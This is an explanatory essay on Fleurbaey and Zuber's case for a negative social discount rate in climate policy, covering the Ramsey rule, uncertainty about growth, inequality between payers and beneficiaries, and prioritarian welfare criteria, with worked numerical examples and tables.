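# Fleurbaey and Zuber's argument for a negative social discount rate

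## What does a social discount rate measure, and should markets set it?

A social discount rate is the yearly return that an investment for the future must earn to be socially worthwhile. To compare costs and benefits at different dates, economists divide a benefit due in t years by (1 + d)^t, where d is the rate, and compare the result with today's cost. At 3%, $1 million in ten years is worth about $744,000 now. A future dollar counts for less than a present one if d is positive, and for more if d is negative.

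The best-known economic studies of climate policy use a positive rate. In *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate* (2013), Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber argue that the right rate for the very long run may be negative. They point out that future growth is uncertain, that climate policies do the most good when the climate turns out badly, and that the people who gain may be poorer than the people who pay.

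Small differences in the rate compound into very large ones. Fleurbaey and Zuber work out how much a $1 investment must return before it beats spending the dollar now:

| Years until the benefit | Required return at 1.4% | Required return at 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.00 | $3.79 |
| 100 | $4.02 | $14.36 |
| 200 | $16.13 | $206.11 |
| 500 | $1,044 | $609,848 |

A project that turns one dollar into ten over a century is therefore worth funding at a discount rate of 1.4% but not at 2.7%. Over 500 years, a project would have to pay back 584 times as much at the higher rate as at the lower one to be worth funding.

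### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the rate from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving. Suppose that a person who consumes c₀ today gives up one dollar, and that a person who consumes cₜ in t years receives e^(dt) dollars, which is what a dollar grows to at rate d with continuous compounding. Write u′(c) for marginal utility, the extra well-being that someone at consumption level c gets from one more dollar. The investment breaks even when the well-being lost equals the well-being gained:

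u′(c₀) = e^(−ρt) × e^(dt) × u′(cₜ)

Here ρ is pure time preference, a discount on well-being merely because it comes later. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

d = ρ + (1/t) × ln[u′(c₀) / u′(cₜ)]

Now let consumption per person grow at a yearly rate g, and let marginal utility fall in proportion to c^(−η) as people get richer. The ratio in the brackets becomes e^(ηgt), and the formula shrinks to the Ramsey rule:

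d = ρ + ηg

The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. With η = 2, doubling someone's consumption divides that value by four, so it would be worth taking up to four dollars from the richer person to give one dollar to someone with half as much. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, observes that people who use this reasoning to discount the future seldom apply it to the present, where η = 2 would call for enormous transfers from the global rich to the global poor.

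With ρ at zero, nobody's well-being counts for less because of their birth date. If η is 2 and consumption grows by 1.5% a year, d is 3%, and a dollar invested for a century must return about $20. If consumption instead shrinks by 1% a year, d is −2%, and the dollar need only return about 14 cents. The required return is lower because later people are poorer, so 14 cents does them about as much good as a dollar does the person who gave it up. Their well-being gets no extra weight.

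Fleurbaey and Zuber generalize the idea in a companion working paper, *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* (2013). They define a person's social priority in a given scenario (one possible course of the future) as how much social welfare rises when that person gets one more dollar. The person-to-person discount rate is then (1/t) times the logarithm of the ratio of the payer's priority to the beneficiary's, where t is the number of years between them. For a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, priority is marginal utility. With η = 2, a beneficiary who lives a century from now and consumes half as much as the payer has four times the payer's priority, so the rate between the two is about −1.4%.

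### Stern, Nordhaus and the market

The 2013 article joined a dispute that began with the *Stern Review*, the report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The review used a rate of 1.4%. Gollier (2012), in *The debate on discounting*, attributes most of that to the growth term, with growth of 1.3% and η = 1. The remaining 0.1 percentage points allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. The American economist William Nordhaus recommended about 5.5%, at which a dollar invested for a century must return roughly $211. The Ramsey rule yields 5.5% if, for instance, ρ is 1.5%, η is 2 and growth is 2%. Stern later suggested that a range of 1.5% to 5% might be better, which is very wide given the table above.

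Both sides accepted the Ramsey rule but disagreed about how to choose ρ and η. On the ethical (or prescriptive) approach, economists choose them by asking how much weight later and richer people ought to have. On the descriptive approach, they choose values that reproduce observed market returns.

In the United States, the choice of discount rate affects policy through the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from one more ton of emissions. A lower discount rate raises the estimate, and a higher estimate supports stricter rules. The Trump administration's 2025 Executive Order 14154 criticizes the measure as illogical, politicized and poorly grounded in science. The Cato Institute's *How should we value future* responds that the number has always rested as much on feelings as on facts.

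### The case from opportunity cost

The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach defended the market rate in their book *Climate Change Justice* (2010), and Fleurbaey and Zuber set out to answer their argument. Posner and Weisbach base it on opportunity cost, the return on the best alternative use of the money. They still hold that members of different generations count equally, and they concede that cost-benefit analysis with discounting can do serious injustice to later people.

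Suppose a climate project earns 2% a year and an ordinary investment earns 5.5%. After a century, a dollar grows to about $7 in the first and about $211 in the second, so descendants would be better off with the ordinary investment. Posner and Weisbach conclude that if the present generation owes the future more, it should save more and exhaust the projects that pay at or near the market rate before accepting any that pay much less. Weisbach had made a similar argument with Cass Sunstein in 2008. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q in *Discounting Sunstein* (2008), mocked its conclusion (the ethical rate is 1.4%, so use 5.5%) but granted that it was broadly correct as a hypothetical statement.

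Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that a rate derived from social welfare already accounts for opportunity costs and also determines how much to invest, which the market rate does not. The example supports this. At a discount rate of 1.4%, the ordinary investment is worth about $53 for each dollar spent and the climate project about $1.80. A government that can fund only one of them will still pick the ordinary investment, because two projects that pay out at the same date keep their ranking at any discount rate. But both are worth more than they cost, so if the only other use of the dollar is consumption today, the climate project should go ahead too. At 5.5%, the climate project is worth only about three cents per dollar spent and would be rejected no matter how the money would otherwise be used.

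The reply holds only if the government includes the better investment among the options it compares. If it evaluates the climate project alone at a 1.4% discount rate and approves it when a fund paying 5.5% to the same descendants is available, it makes the mistake that Posner and Weisbach describe.

Farber (2012), in *Climate Justice*, a review of the book, doubts that such a fund exists. A market return measures opportunity cost only if the lost alternative is an investment that pays out in the same future year, and few if any investments have payoff periods longer than a century. Posner and Weisbach answer that it is hard to imagine that no other projects have returns closer to the market's. Farber finds this unpersuasive because they name none.

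They also argue that climate policy is no more secure than a fund, because a later generation could go back to burning fossil fuels. Farber thinks the temptation to raid a fund grows with time, since a trust meant to pay out after 200 years gets larger every year. Going back to fossil fuels, by contrast, becomes less attractive with time once a society has let its coal plants and refineries decay and has made renewable energy cheap. Nobody can test this claim about political behavior over centuries, but the burden of proof seems to lie with those who would turn down a real project in favor of a fund that no one has set up.

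### What does the project displace?

Gollier, writing in the same journal issue as Fleurbaey and Zuber, proposed a way to reconcile the two camps, which he calls positivists and ethicists. He argues that each is right for a different source of funding. If a green project takes money from productive capital, the market rate is the correct test, because a project with a lower return would leave future generations with less. If the project is funded by cutting consumption, the ethical rate applies, because it tests whether the later gain in well-being justifies the present loss.

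He gives the example of a safe project that returns 3% within a few decades. Moving capital into it from a sector that returns 2% is worthwhile, but on his figures, asking people to consume less to fund it is not. Growth of 2% with η = 2 gives an ethical rate of 4%, or about 3.5% once he allows for uncertainty, and both are higher than the project's return.

Here the ethical rate is higher than the market rate, although ethical arguments are usually expected to favor a lower one. "The market rate" is also ambiguous, because different assets have different returns. Gollier reports that from 1900 to 2006, American Treasury bills returned 1.0% a year after inflation, ten-year Treasury bonds 1.9% and shares 6.6%. Over a century, a dollar grows to less than $3 at 1.0% and to almost $600 at 6.6%. Discounting climate benefits at a market rate therefore requires deciding which asset the benefits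 resemble, which depends on whether they arrive in good times or bad.

Gollier adds that no safe assets are traded for horizons beyond about 30 years. An investor who wants a safe payoff in 60 years has to buy a 30-year bond and then reinvest at a rate that is still unknown. Positivists therefore also need ethical principles and economic models. Gollier himself recommends 1% to 2% for safe benefits more than a century away, and a higher rate for projects whose benefits are largest when the economy does well. The rate for safe benefits is close to Stern's figure and still above zero.

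### Is it undemocratic to depart from market rates?

Fleurbaey and Zuber also address the objection that a non-market rate is undemocratic because market rates reflect what people choose, and officials who replace them substitute their own values for the public's. They write in the working paper that the decision to match market rates is itself an ethical choice and, like any other, needs a normative justification.

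Tarsney discusses at more length the version of the democratic argument that appeals to people's observed impatience. Many people wish they were less impatient, so they may not want officials to act on their impatience for them. People also prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are distant, but switch to the smaller one as it comes near. A government that copied them would keep abandoning its own plans. Tarsney also cites the philosopher John Broome's point that future generations, whose interests are at stake, have no vote.

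His strongest objection is that even if representatives must do what voters want, voters still have to decide what to want, and the arguments about discounting are addressed to them. An official has no authority to impose a negative rate on an unwilling public, but that doesn't settle which rate is right.

Weisbach has since moved closer to Fleurbaey and Zuber's view, or at least clarified that he already shared some of it. In a 2021 exchange with the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, he stressed that *Climate Change Justice* takes an explicitly ethical position, starting from the claim that a person's moral worth does not depend on place or time. He also agreed that an economist's realism about climate policy needs an ethical justification. He was answering Gardiner, but Fleurbaey and Zuber agree with him on this point, which makes it hard to treat the market rate as a neutral default.

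### Why market rates fade with the horizon

Most discounting models treat each generation as if it lived for a single period. In their working paper Fleurbaey and Zuber let people live for many periods, so that generations overlap, and then ask where individuals' own discount rates enter the social one. For a payer i today and a beneficiary j in t years, in a single scenario, their result comes to

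d = (rⱼaⱼ − rᵢaᵢ)/t + [(t + aᵢ − aⱼ)/t] × D

Here aᵢ is the payer's age today, and aⱼ is the beneficiary's age when the money arrives. The rates rᵢ and rⱼ are those at which each person would trade consumption early in life for consumption at that age. D is the social discount rate between the two people at the start of their lives, and it depends on how well off each is.

When payer and beneficiary are the same person, as with someone saving for retirement, D disappears and only that person's own rate remains. Financial markets consist largely of trades like this, so their rates are good evidence of the discount rate to use for short-term public investments. As t grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the multiplier on D approaches one. The difficulty Gollier raised was that no safe asset runs beyond 30 years. There is a deeper problem in light of the formula, because even a 200-year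 bond would trade among people now alive, and its price would reflect what they want to do with their own money.

The further away the benefit is, the less the personal rate affects the social rate and the more D does. In an invented example, the payer is just starting adult life, and the beneficiary has a personal rate of 3% and will be 40 years into adult life when the money arrives. Later-born people will be poorer, so D is −2%. For a benefit 50 years away, the personal rate contributes 2.4 percentage points and D subtracts 0.4, giving a social rate of 2%. For a benefit 400 years away, the personal rate contributes only 0.3 points and D subtracts 1.8, giving a social rate of −1.5%.

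## How can uncertain growth and inequality push the long-run rate below zero?

Suppose consumption per person will either grow by 1% a year forever or shrink by 1% a year forever, with equal probability. Pure time preference is zero and η is 2, so the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 2% in the growing economy and −2% in the shrinking one. Because the investment is meant to produce well-being, we should average marginal utility across the two scenarios rather than average the two rates, which would give zero.

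After a century of growth, people consume 2.7 times as much as today, and an extra dollar does them 14% as much good as it does now. After a century of decline, they consume 37% as much as today, and an extra dollar does 7.4 times as much good. Averaged across the two scenarios, an extra dollar does about 3.8 times as much good as it does now. An investment with a sure return therefore has to pay back only 27 cents on the dollar to be worthwhile, so the discount rate is −1.3% a year, even though average consumption across the two scenarios is 54% higher than today.

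Fleurbaey and Zuber use a two-scenario economy of this kind in their working paper. If p is the probability of growth, the rate for a sure return is

d = −(1/t) × ln[p × e^(−ηgt) + (1 − p) × e^(ηgt)]

As t increases, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero and the second grows without limit, so d tends to −ηg, or −2%. The probability of decline affects only how long this takes. If that probability is 10% instead of 50%, the rate is still 1.0% at 50 years, falls to zero after about 110 years and reaches −1.5% at 500 years.

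The limit shouldn't be taken too literally, because after 500 years of 1% annual decline, the counterpart of someone who lives on $50,000 a year today would live on $337. It is more useful to ask whether plausible risks can make the rate negative within a few centuries.

Aalbers, Ruijter and Oosterlee (2014), in *The social discount rate under a stochastic A2 scenario*, put uncertain warming into a model of economic growth. In their scenario, emissions follow a high path until 2100, then fall enough to stabilize temperature in the median case. Their rate for a sure payoff starts at 1% in 2010. If damage rises with the square of temperature, as Nordhaus assumed, the rate is still 0.6% for payoffs in 2300. If damage rises more steeply at high temperatures, as Weitzman proposed, the rate is negative for payoffs from 2180 onward and reaches −2.0% by 2300. This result doesn't depend on treating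 all generations equally, since they use a pure time preference of 1.5%. The rate doesn't start to fall before 2100 in either case, because the oceans warm slowly and catastrophic temperatures are very unlikely this century. The sign of the rate depends mostly on how much damage extreme warming does, which is hard to estimate because nobody has observed such warming.

### Weitzman, Gollier and the dismal theorem

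Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that governments should discount the far future at the lowest rate they consider possible. Gollier argued in 2004 for something close to the opposite. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability, and the horizon is 200 years. The present value of a future dollar is then either 13.5 cents or almost nothing. The average is 6.8 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.35%, because nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. But a dollar invested today will grow to either $7 or $22,026, and the average of those corresponds to a rate of 4.65%, because nearly all of it comes from the 5% case.

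Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that neither Weitzman nor Gollier started from a social welfare function, so neither could show which average was right. Their own formula yields both results as special cases. If the return is certain and only growth is uncertain, the discount rate approaches the lowest possible rate in the long run, as Weitzman held. Gollier's result holds if the investment's return equals the discount rate in every scenario, for instance because returns match growth and η is 1. The investment then just breaks even in each scenario, so the required expected return equals the investment's own expected return, which over long periods depends mostly on the highest possible return.

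In Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem", average marginal utility is infinite if very bad scenarios are likely enough, so the discount rate is minus infinity. Suppose each scenario in an infinite list has half the probability and half the consumption of the one before. With η = 2, marginal utility quadruples at each step while the probability halves, so each scenario adds twice as much to the average as the last, and the sum grows without limit. A rate of minus infinity can't help choose between projects, since any project with a sure payoff would pass. Fleurbaey and Zuber's long-run result doesn't require infinite marginal utility. It uses a finite number of scenarios, and in the earlier example the rate never falls below −2%.

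### Does climate policy pay most when people are poor?

So far the return has been the same in both scenarios. When it varies, the discount rate depends on the return's covariance with social priority, meaning whether the investment pays more when its recipients need the money more. The table compares three investments in the economy with an equal chance of 1% growth and 1% decline. Each rate applies to the investment's expected return.

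| Years until the benefit | Same return in both scenarios | Return proportional to consumption | Return only if consumption shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.9% | 0% | −2% |
| 100 | −1.3% | 0% | −2% |
| 200 | −1.7% | 0% | −2% |
| 500 | −1.9% | 0% | −2% |

The second investment pays mostly when people are rich, which cancels the effect of uncertain growth. In general, if η is above 1, the long-run rate for such an investment is −(η − 2)g, which is zero with η = 2 and would be −1% with η = 3. The third investment pays only when people are poor, so its discount rate is the rate for the bad scenario at every horizon.

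Most governments ignore this difference. Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2022), in *Stress discounting*, compare a railway, which is most useful in a growing economy, with facilities for mass vaccination, which are most useful in a pandemic that ruins the economy. A government that uses a single discount rate values the two equally if their expected benefits are equal. Since 2013, France has had a system that adjusts the rate to each project's risk, but very few evaluators have tried to estimate that risk, even for projects costing tens of billions of euros. They mostly use the default, which amounts to a single rate of 4.5%.

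Cherbonnier and colleagues propose an easier method, modeled on the stress tests that regulators impose on banks. An analyst imagines two futures, one with ordinary growth and one with an unlikely economic catastrophe, and estimates the project's benefits in each. The analyst then discounts each set of benefits at the Ramsey rate for that future and averages the two values, weighted by probability. In the economy above, a dollar that arrives in a century only if consumption has grown is worth 7 cents today, while one that arrives only if consumption has shrunk is worth $3.69, even though each has a 50% chance of arriving.

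Fleurbaey and Zuber's case for a negative rate relies on climate policy being more like the vaccination facilities than the railway. Climate policy may well do the most good when the climate turns out badly, but people need not be poor in that scenario. A world that has grown quickly will probably have emitted more, and it will have more to lose from floods and heat. If so, cutting emissions would do the most good in scenarios where the climate is bad and people are rich.

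Gollier (2012), in *Term structures of discount rates for risky investments*, concludes that this is the usual case. He puts the "beta" of climate mitigation at about 1.3, so its benefits are about 1.3% higher when consumption is 1% higher. On his figures, the rate for mitigation rises from 1.3% for short horizons to 4.6% for extremely long ones. The rate rises with the horizon if beta is above half of η and falls if it is below. The same threshold applies in the two-scenario economy, where a beta of 1.3 with η = 2 gives a long-run rate of +0.6% instead of −2%. Gollier (2014), in *Discounting and Growth*, accepts that lasting shocks to growth are a robust reason for lower long-run rates, but adds that a risk premium is needed if climate damage rises with consumption.

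The disagreement is about which uncertainty matters most. If future generations' wealth depends mainly on technology and productivity, Gollier's beta is the better guide and the rate is probably positive. If warming could be severe enough to determine whether they are rich or poor, climate policy brings the largest benefits in the poor scenarios. Fleurbaey and Zuber say in the working paper that this second possibility "may be the case," which seems about right. Cherbonnier and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by combining the two economic scenarios with two climate scenarios and estimating the benefits in all four combinations.

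### When the payer is rich and the beneficiary is poor

These examples assume that everyone alive at a given date has the same consumption. Inequality doesn't necessarily change the result. Suppose that the rich consume five times as much as the poor today, and that both groups' consumption doubles over a century. With η = 2, the person-to-person discount rate is 1.4% both from rich to rich and from poor to poor. Gollier (2015), in *Discounting, Inequality and Economic Convergence*, finds more generally that inequality has no effect on the rate if relative inequality is permanent and η is constant.

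Inequality affects the discount rate if it changes over time, or if those who pay and those who benefit hold different positions in the consumption distribution. A more unequal future lowers the rate because more people will be in great need. Making today's poor pay raises the rate. In the example, if today's rich pay and the future poor benefit, the payer still consumes two and a half times as much as the beneficiary after a century of growth, and the rate is −1.8%.

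Climate policy may well be a transfer of this kind. Tol (2013), in *Modified Ramsey Discounting for Climate Change*, notes that international agreements call for rich countries to take the lead in cutting emissions, while the evidence indicates that the poor would suffer most from warming. The ordinary Ramsey rule treats payer and beneficiary as the same representative person at two dates. Tol replaced the beneficiary with an average victim, whose consumption is the average across regions, weighted by each region's share of the damage from one more ton of emissions. He then estimated the social cost of carbon with a 16-region model of the world. The table shows his estimates in dollars per metric ton of carbon.

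| Assumptions | Standard Ramsey rule | Modified rule, with the United States paying |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1%, η = 1 | $17 | $297 |
| ρ = 3%, η = 1 | $0.53 | $20 |
| ρ = 1%, η = 2 | $0.96 | $489 |

Raising η from 1 to 2 lowers the standard estimate and raises the modified one. Under the standard rule, a higher η means only that growth makes future damage matter less. Under the modified rule, it also gives more weight to the gap between Americans and the victims, and in Tol's model this second effect is stronger. The dollar amounts come from an old model and are out of date, and Tol leaves out uncertainty and inequality within regions. But changing who pays multiplies the estimate by 17 in the first row and by about 500 in the last.

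### The worst-off in the worst scenarios

Fleurbaey and Zuber combine risk and inequality in a result about the very long run. Let rₛ be the investment's rate of return in scenario s, and dᵢⱼₛ the person-to-person discount rate between payer i and beneficiary j in that scenario. As t grows, the social discount rate approaches

d = maxₛ rₛ − minᵢ maxₛ,ⱼ (rₛ − dᵢⱼₛ)

In the usual case, where the same present people are worst off whatever the future brings, the formula works as follows:

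1. In each scenario, find the person-to-person rate between the worst-off payer and the worst-off beneficiary.
2. Subtract it from the investment's return in that scenario to get a net return.
3. Take the largest net return in any scenario, and subtract it from the largest gross return in any scenario.

If the return is the same everywhere, it cancels out, and the long-run rate is the lowest of the worst-off-to-worst-off rates. The probabilities of the scenarios and the way people divide the costs and benefits do not affect this long-run rate. They multiply the value of the investment by an amount that does not keep growing with time, so their effect on a yearly rate becomes negligible when spread over enough years.

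The result requires every future person to receive at least some fixed minimum share of the benefit, however small. If the poorest received none of it, their needs would not affect the rate. Convergence can also be extremely slow. Fleurbaey and Zuber calculate that when billions of people share the benefit and the worst scenario has a probability of about 1%, it could take more than 3,000 years before the error is guaranteed to be below one percentage point. They concede that this may make the approximation useless, since the consequences that matter for a decision may come much sooner.

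*Pour des taux d'escompte équitables* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2012) illustrates the result with a simulation in RICE-2010, a regional model of the climate and the economy. The long-run rate was again close to the rate that would apply if only poor people paid and only poor people benefited.

From this, Fleurbaey and Zuber inferred in the 2012 version of their climate article that the rate is probably negative, but this needs the extra assumption that the poorest people in the worst scenario are poorer than the poorest people today. If they are equally poor, the poor-to-poor rate is zero. For the rate to stay well below zero at longer and longer horizons, the poorest must keep getting poorer, and they can only get so poor and still survive. If today's poorest live on $2 a day and nobody can survive on less than $1, then with η = 2 the poor-to-poor rate can't be lower than −1.4% at 100 years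 or −0.3% at 500 years.

The working paper gives a numerical example of this. Half the population is rich and half is poor, and the rich consume five times as much as the poor. There is a 90% chance that consumption grows by 1.5% a year for the rich and 1.3% for the poor, and a 10% chance that it never grows. η is 2, and everyone shares the cost and the benefit equally. The middle column below gives the rate for a sure return under these assumptions. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the rate recalculated for the case where only the rich pay and everyone still benefits equally.

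| Years until the benefit | Everyone pays | Only the rich pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1% | −3.0% |
| 100 | 1.8% | −0.8% |
| 200 | 1.1% | −0.2% |
| 500 | 0.5% | −0.1% |

When everyone pays, the rate falls toward zero but never becomes negative, because nobody gets poorer in either scenario. Concentrating the payoff in the bad scenario lowers the rate to zero at once but no further. If the investment pays in both scenarios but earns one percentage point more a year in the bad one, the rate is 1.9% at 50 years and 1.2% at 100. (The working paper prints these rates with a minus sign, apparently by mistake.)

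When only the rich pay, the rate is negative throughout. This makes the project a good use of money that the rich would otherwise spend on themselves, but they could also give the money to people who are poor now. Compared with an extra dollar for a rich person today, an extra dollar does 25 times as much good for a poor person today and only about 4.5 times as much for the average beneficiary in 50 years. To do as much good as a direct transfer to today's poor, the 50-year project would have to return 3.4% a year. Posner and Weisbach's opportunity-cost argument about financial investments therefore applies to transfers as well, and it is harder to dismiss here because poor people who could use the money certainly exist.

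### Is it still a discount rate?

Tarsney accepts the mathematics of the long-run result but thinks it shows that discounting is the wrong tool. Suppose one person will live 50 years from now and another 100 years from now, and both will consume half as much as the person paying. With η = 1, a dollar does either of them twice as much good as it does the payer. Expressing that factor of two as a yearly rate compounded over 50 or 100 years requires −1.4% for the first person and −0.7% for the second. The factor depends on how poor each person is, not on when they live, so the "rate" is only a roundabout way to express it.

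The objection applies fully to the last column of the table above. The rate there goes from −3.0% to −0.1% mostly because the calculation divides a fixed gap between rich and poor by more and more years, although the change looks like growing indifference to the future. The objection applies less well to the economy that shrinks by 1% a year, because each additional year makes people there poorer, and a rate of −2% compactly and accurately describes how the value of a dollar changes.

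Fleurbaey and Zuber also warn, at the end of the working paper, that comparing a climate policy's total return with one economy-wide discount rate may be "at best quite roundabout and at worst very misleading." In the example with rich payers, a dollar that arrives in 500 years should count for about 1.3 times as much as a dollar today. An official who applied the 50-year rate of −3.0% to that dollar would count it for more than three million times as much.

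## Does giving extra priority to the worst off lower the rate further?

So far, a dollar has counted for more when it goes to a poorer person only because it does that person more good. In the 2013 article, Fleurbaey and Zuber also argue for "going beyond classical utilitarian calculus" to give extra priority to the worst off. That priority can push the long-run rate further below zero or make it positive, depending on how it enters the calculation.

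Utilitarians ignore how well-being is distributed. *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two societies. In one, half the people have a well-being of 1 and half have 3. In the other, everyone has slightly less than 2. A utilitarian prefers the unequal society because its total is higher.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, add that the utilitarian formula uses the same parameter, η, to describe how willing people are to gamble with their own consumption and to determine how far a poor generation's claims outweigh a rich one's. The formula therefore can't represent the view of someone who is relaxed about their own risks but cares a great deal about inequality.

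The diminishing value of money, priority for the worst off, and aversion to risk for society as a whole are separate ideas, and none of them discounts people for being born later. The diminishing value of money, which η measures, means that an extra dollar does a person less good the richer they are. Prioritarians give a gain in well-being more weight if the person who gets it is badly off. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, express this by transforming each person's well-being with a function φ that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, and adding up the results. Aversion to risk for society as a whole is a preference for a safe level of social welfare over a gamble with the same average.

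### Two people and two lotteries

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of ending up with a well-being of 4 and a 50% chance of ending up with 1. In a shared lottery, they both get 4 or both get 1. In a rival lottery, one gets 4 and the other gets 1.

An ex ante evaluation looks at each person's expected well-being, which is 2.5 for both people in both lotteries, so it ranks the lotteries equally. An ex post evaluation judges the final distribution in each scenario and then averages over scenarios. Fleurbaey and Zuber evaluate ex post, using the equally distributed equivalent. This is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution:

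E = φ⁻¹[(1/n) × Σφ(uᵢ)]

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is person i's well-being, and φ⁻¹ reverses the transformation φ. If φ is the square root and two people have well-being of 1 and 4, the average square root is 1.5, so E is 2.25. The table adds a third option, in which both people get 2.3 for certain.

| Option | Expected well-being of each person | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
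|---|---|---|---|
| Shared lottery | 2.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Rival lottery | 2.5 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 2.3 each for certain | 2.3 | 3.03 | 2.30 |

The sum of square roots is also an ex post measure, but it ranks the two lotteries equally and puts the safe option above both. Ana and Ben both prefer the shared lottery to a certain 2.3, and that lottery always leaves them equally well off. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore object that the sum overrides people's attitudes to risk. The equally distributed equivalent avoids this because, when everyone is certain to end up equally well off, it ranks options by their expected well-being.

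Applied to climate change, the criterion treats a risk that strikes everyone together as less bad than one that gives each person the same odds but ruins only some of them. It includes no extra aversion to a bad outcome for the whole world. Taking the square root of E before averaging over scenarios would add such an aversion. Both lotteries would then score 1.5, which is their value under the additive criterion divided by two. The additive criterion thus combines priority for the worse off with an equally strong aversion to risk for society. Real climate risks have both features, since a hot scenario affects everyone but hurts some regions far more, and Fleurbaey and Zuber's criterion penalizes that inequality.

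### Priority magnifies growth and decline

In their working paper Fleurbaey and Zuber derive the social priority that follows from the equally distributed equivalent:

Wᵢ = u′(cᵢ) × φ′(uᵢ) / [n × φ′(E)]

Marginal utility, u′, is the utilitarian part. The factor φ′(uᵢ) gives more weight to people with low well-being. The denominator, which the additive criterion leaves out, is the same for everyone in a scenario but differs between scenarios.

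With η = 2, well-being at consumption c can be written as −1/c, so marginal utility is 1/c². When the strength of priority, γ, is 1, the paper's transformation is φ(u) = −u²/2, and φ′(u) is 1/c. Multiplying marginal utility by φ′(u) gives 1/c³, so the exponent on consumption rises from 2 to 3. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year for certain, the discount rate is 4.5% instead of 3%. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the rate is −3% instead of −2%. When the payer consumes two and a half times as much as a beneficiary a century later, the rate also falls, from −1.8% to −2.7%.

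If growth is uncertain, extra priority for the worst off can raise the rate at short horizons and lower it at long ones. The table uses the previous section's economy, which has a 90% probability of growing by 1% a year and a 10% probability of shrinking by 1% a year. The return is certain.

| Years until the benefit | Utilitarian rate | Additive prioritarian rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
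| 50 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | −0.7% |
| 200 | −0.9% | −1.8% |

The discount rate over 20 years depends mostly on the likelihood that beneficiaries will be richer, but over a century the small chance that they will be much poorer matters more. Giving extra priority to the worst off turns the rate negative at a shorter horizon.

### How the equally distributed equivalent can reverse the result

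The additive calculation ignores the denominator φ′(E). The first example in the working paper includes it, and the results are very different. Consumption again grows or shrinks at a constant rate for the T years that humanity lasts. If η = 2, γ = 1, g = 1% and T is more than six times t, the rate for a sure return tends to +3% at long horizons, compared with −2% under utilitarianism.

The rates below, calculated from the paper's formula, are for people living 100 years from now, assuming growth and decline are equally likely. For comparison, the utilitarian rate is −1.3% and the additive prioritarian rate is −2.3%, however long humanity lasts.

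| Years until the last generation | Rate under the equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.7% |
| 200 | −0.9% |
| 300 | 0% |
| 500 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% |

This is because priority now depends on a person's rank among all generations in the same scenario. If humanity lasts 1,000 years, the people of year 100 are poorer than nine-tenths of all generations in the growing economy and richer than nine-tenths in the shrinking one. When the economy shrinks, the poverty of later generations lowers E, and helping people who are comparatively well off does little to raise it. A dollar for the people of year 100 therefore counts about 55 times as much in the growing economy as in the shrinking one, even though they consume 7.4 times as much in the growing economy.

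This also reverses the insurance argument for climate policy. With a 1,000-year horizon, an investment that pays only if consumption shrinks has a discount rate of 6.3%, compared with 3.0% for a sure return and 2.4% for a return proportional to consumption. Under utilitarianism, the first investment has the lowest rate of the three.

The example is extreme, because over 1,000 years consumption either rises to 22,000 times today's level or falls to 1/22,000 of it. If growth or decline instead stops after a century and consumption then stays level, the rate at 100 years is between −1.7% and −0.9%, no matter how long humanity survives. A positive rate therefore requires the scenarios to keep diverging long after the beneficiaries have died.

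### A revised Ramsey rule

In the 2015 article, Fleurbaey and Zuber work out what a broader family of such criteria does to the Ramsey rule. For a sure return, and in the simple case they use as an illustration, the result comes to roughly

d = x − (1/t) × ln(E[μⱼ] / μᵢ) + (1 − k)m + C

Here x is the yearly risk of extinction, and μ is marginal utility times φ′, as in the additive criterion, with E[μⱼ] its average over the scenarios in which the beneficiary exists. As for the other terms, m is the growth rate of humanity's total population over all generations, and k measures how strongly social welfare responds to that total. If k is below 1, each person counts for less when the total population is larger. Later people belong to larger total populations on average, because they exist only if humanity has lasted that long. With m at 1% and k at one half, this effect adds half a percentage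 point to the rate.

The last term, C, reflects differences in social welfare between scenarios. It lowers the rate if the beneficiary tends to be badly off when society as a whole is doing well, and raises it in the opposite case. In the 1,000-year example, C raises the rate by about 5.3 percentage points, from −2.3% to 3.0%. C is zero if E is about the same in every scenario and population size doesn't depend on how consumption develops. Fleurbaey and Zuber think E could be that stable if society cares strongly about inequality and every scenario contains many poor people, for instance because many people in the past were poor.

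Whether Weitzman's dismal theorem holds, sending the rate to minus infinity, also depends on C. When C is zero, the theorem requires weaker conditions, since marginal utility at subsistence can be finite as long as society gives absolute priority to lifting people above that level. When E varies, the theorem can fail. Fleurbaey and Zuber give an example in which φ is the logarithm and growth is equally likely to take any value between a very low floor and a ceiling. If humanity lasts long enough, lowering the floor without limit leaves the rate finite and close to the highest possible growth rate, and the catastrophic scenarios have almost no effect on it.

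Fleurbaey and Zuber concede that this bonus for good scenarios may seem disturbing, but they reply that it matters only when choosing between helping one poor person in a good scenario and one in a bad scenario. Flood defenses help many more badly off people when disaster strikes, which may be enough to make them worth more than a new transport link. But this reply concerns how much good a project does, not how much weight each dollar of benefit gets. In the working paper's example, everyone alive in year t is equally poor and shares the benefit, and the good scenario still gets the bonus.

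### Prioritarian estimates of the social cost of carbon

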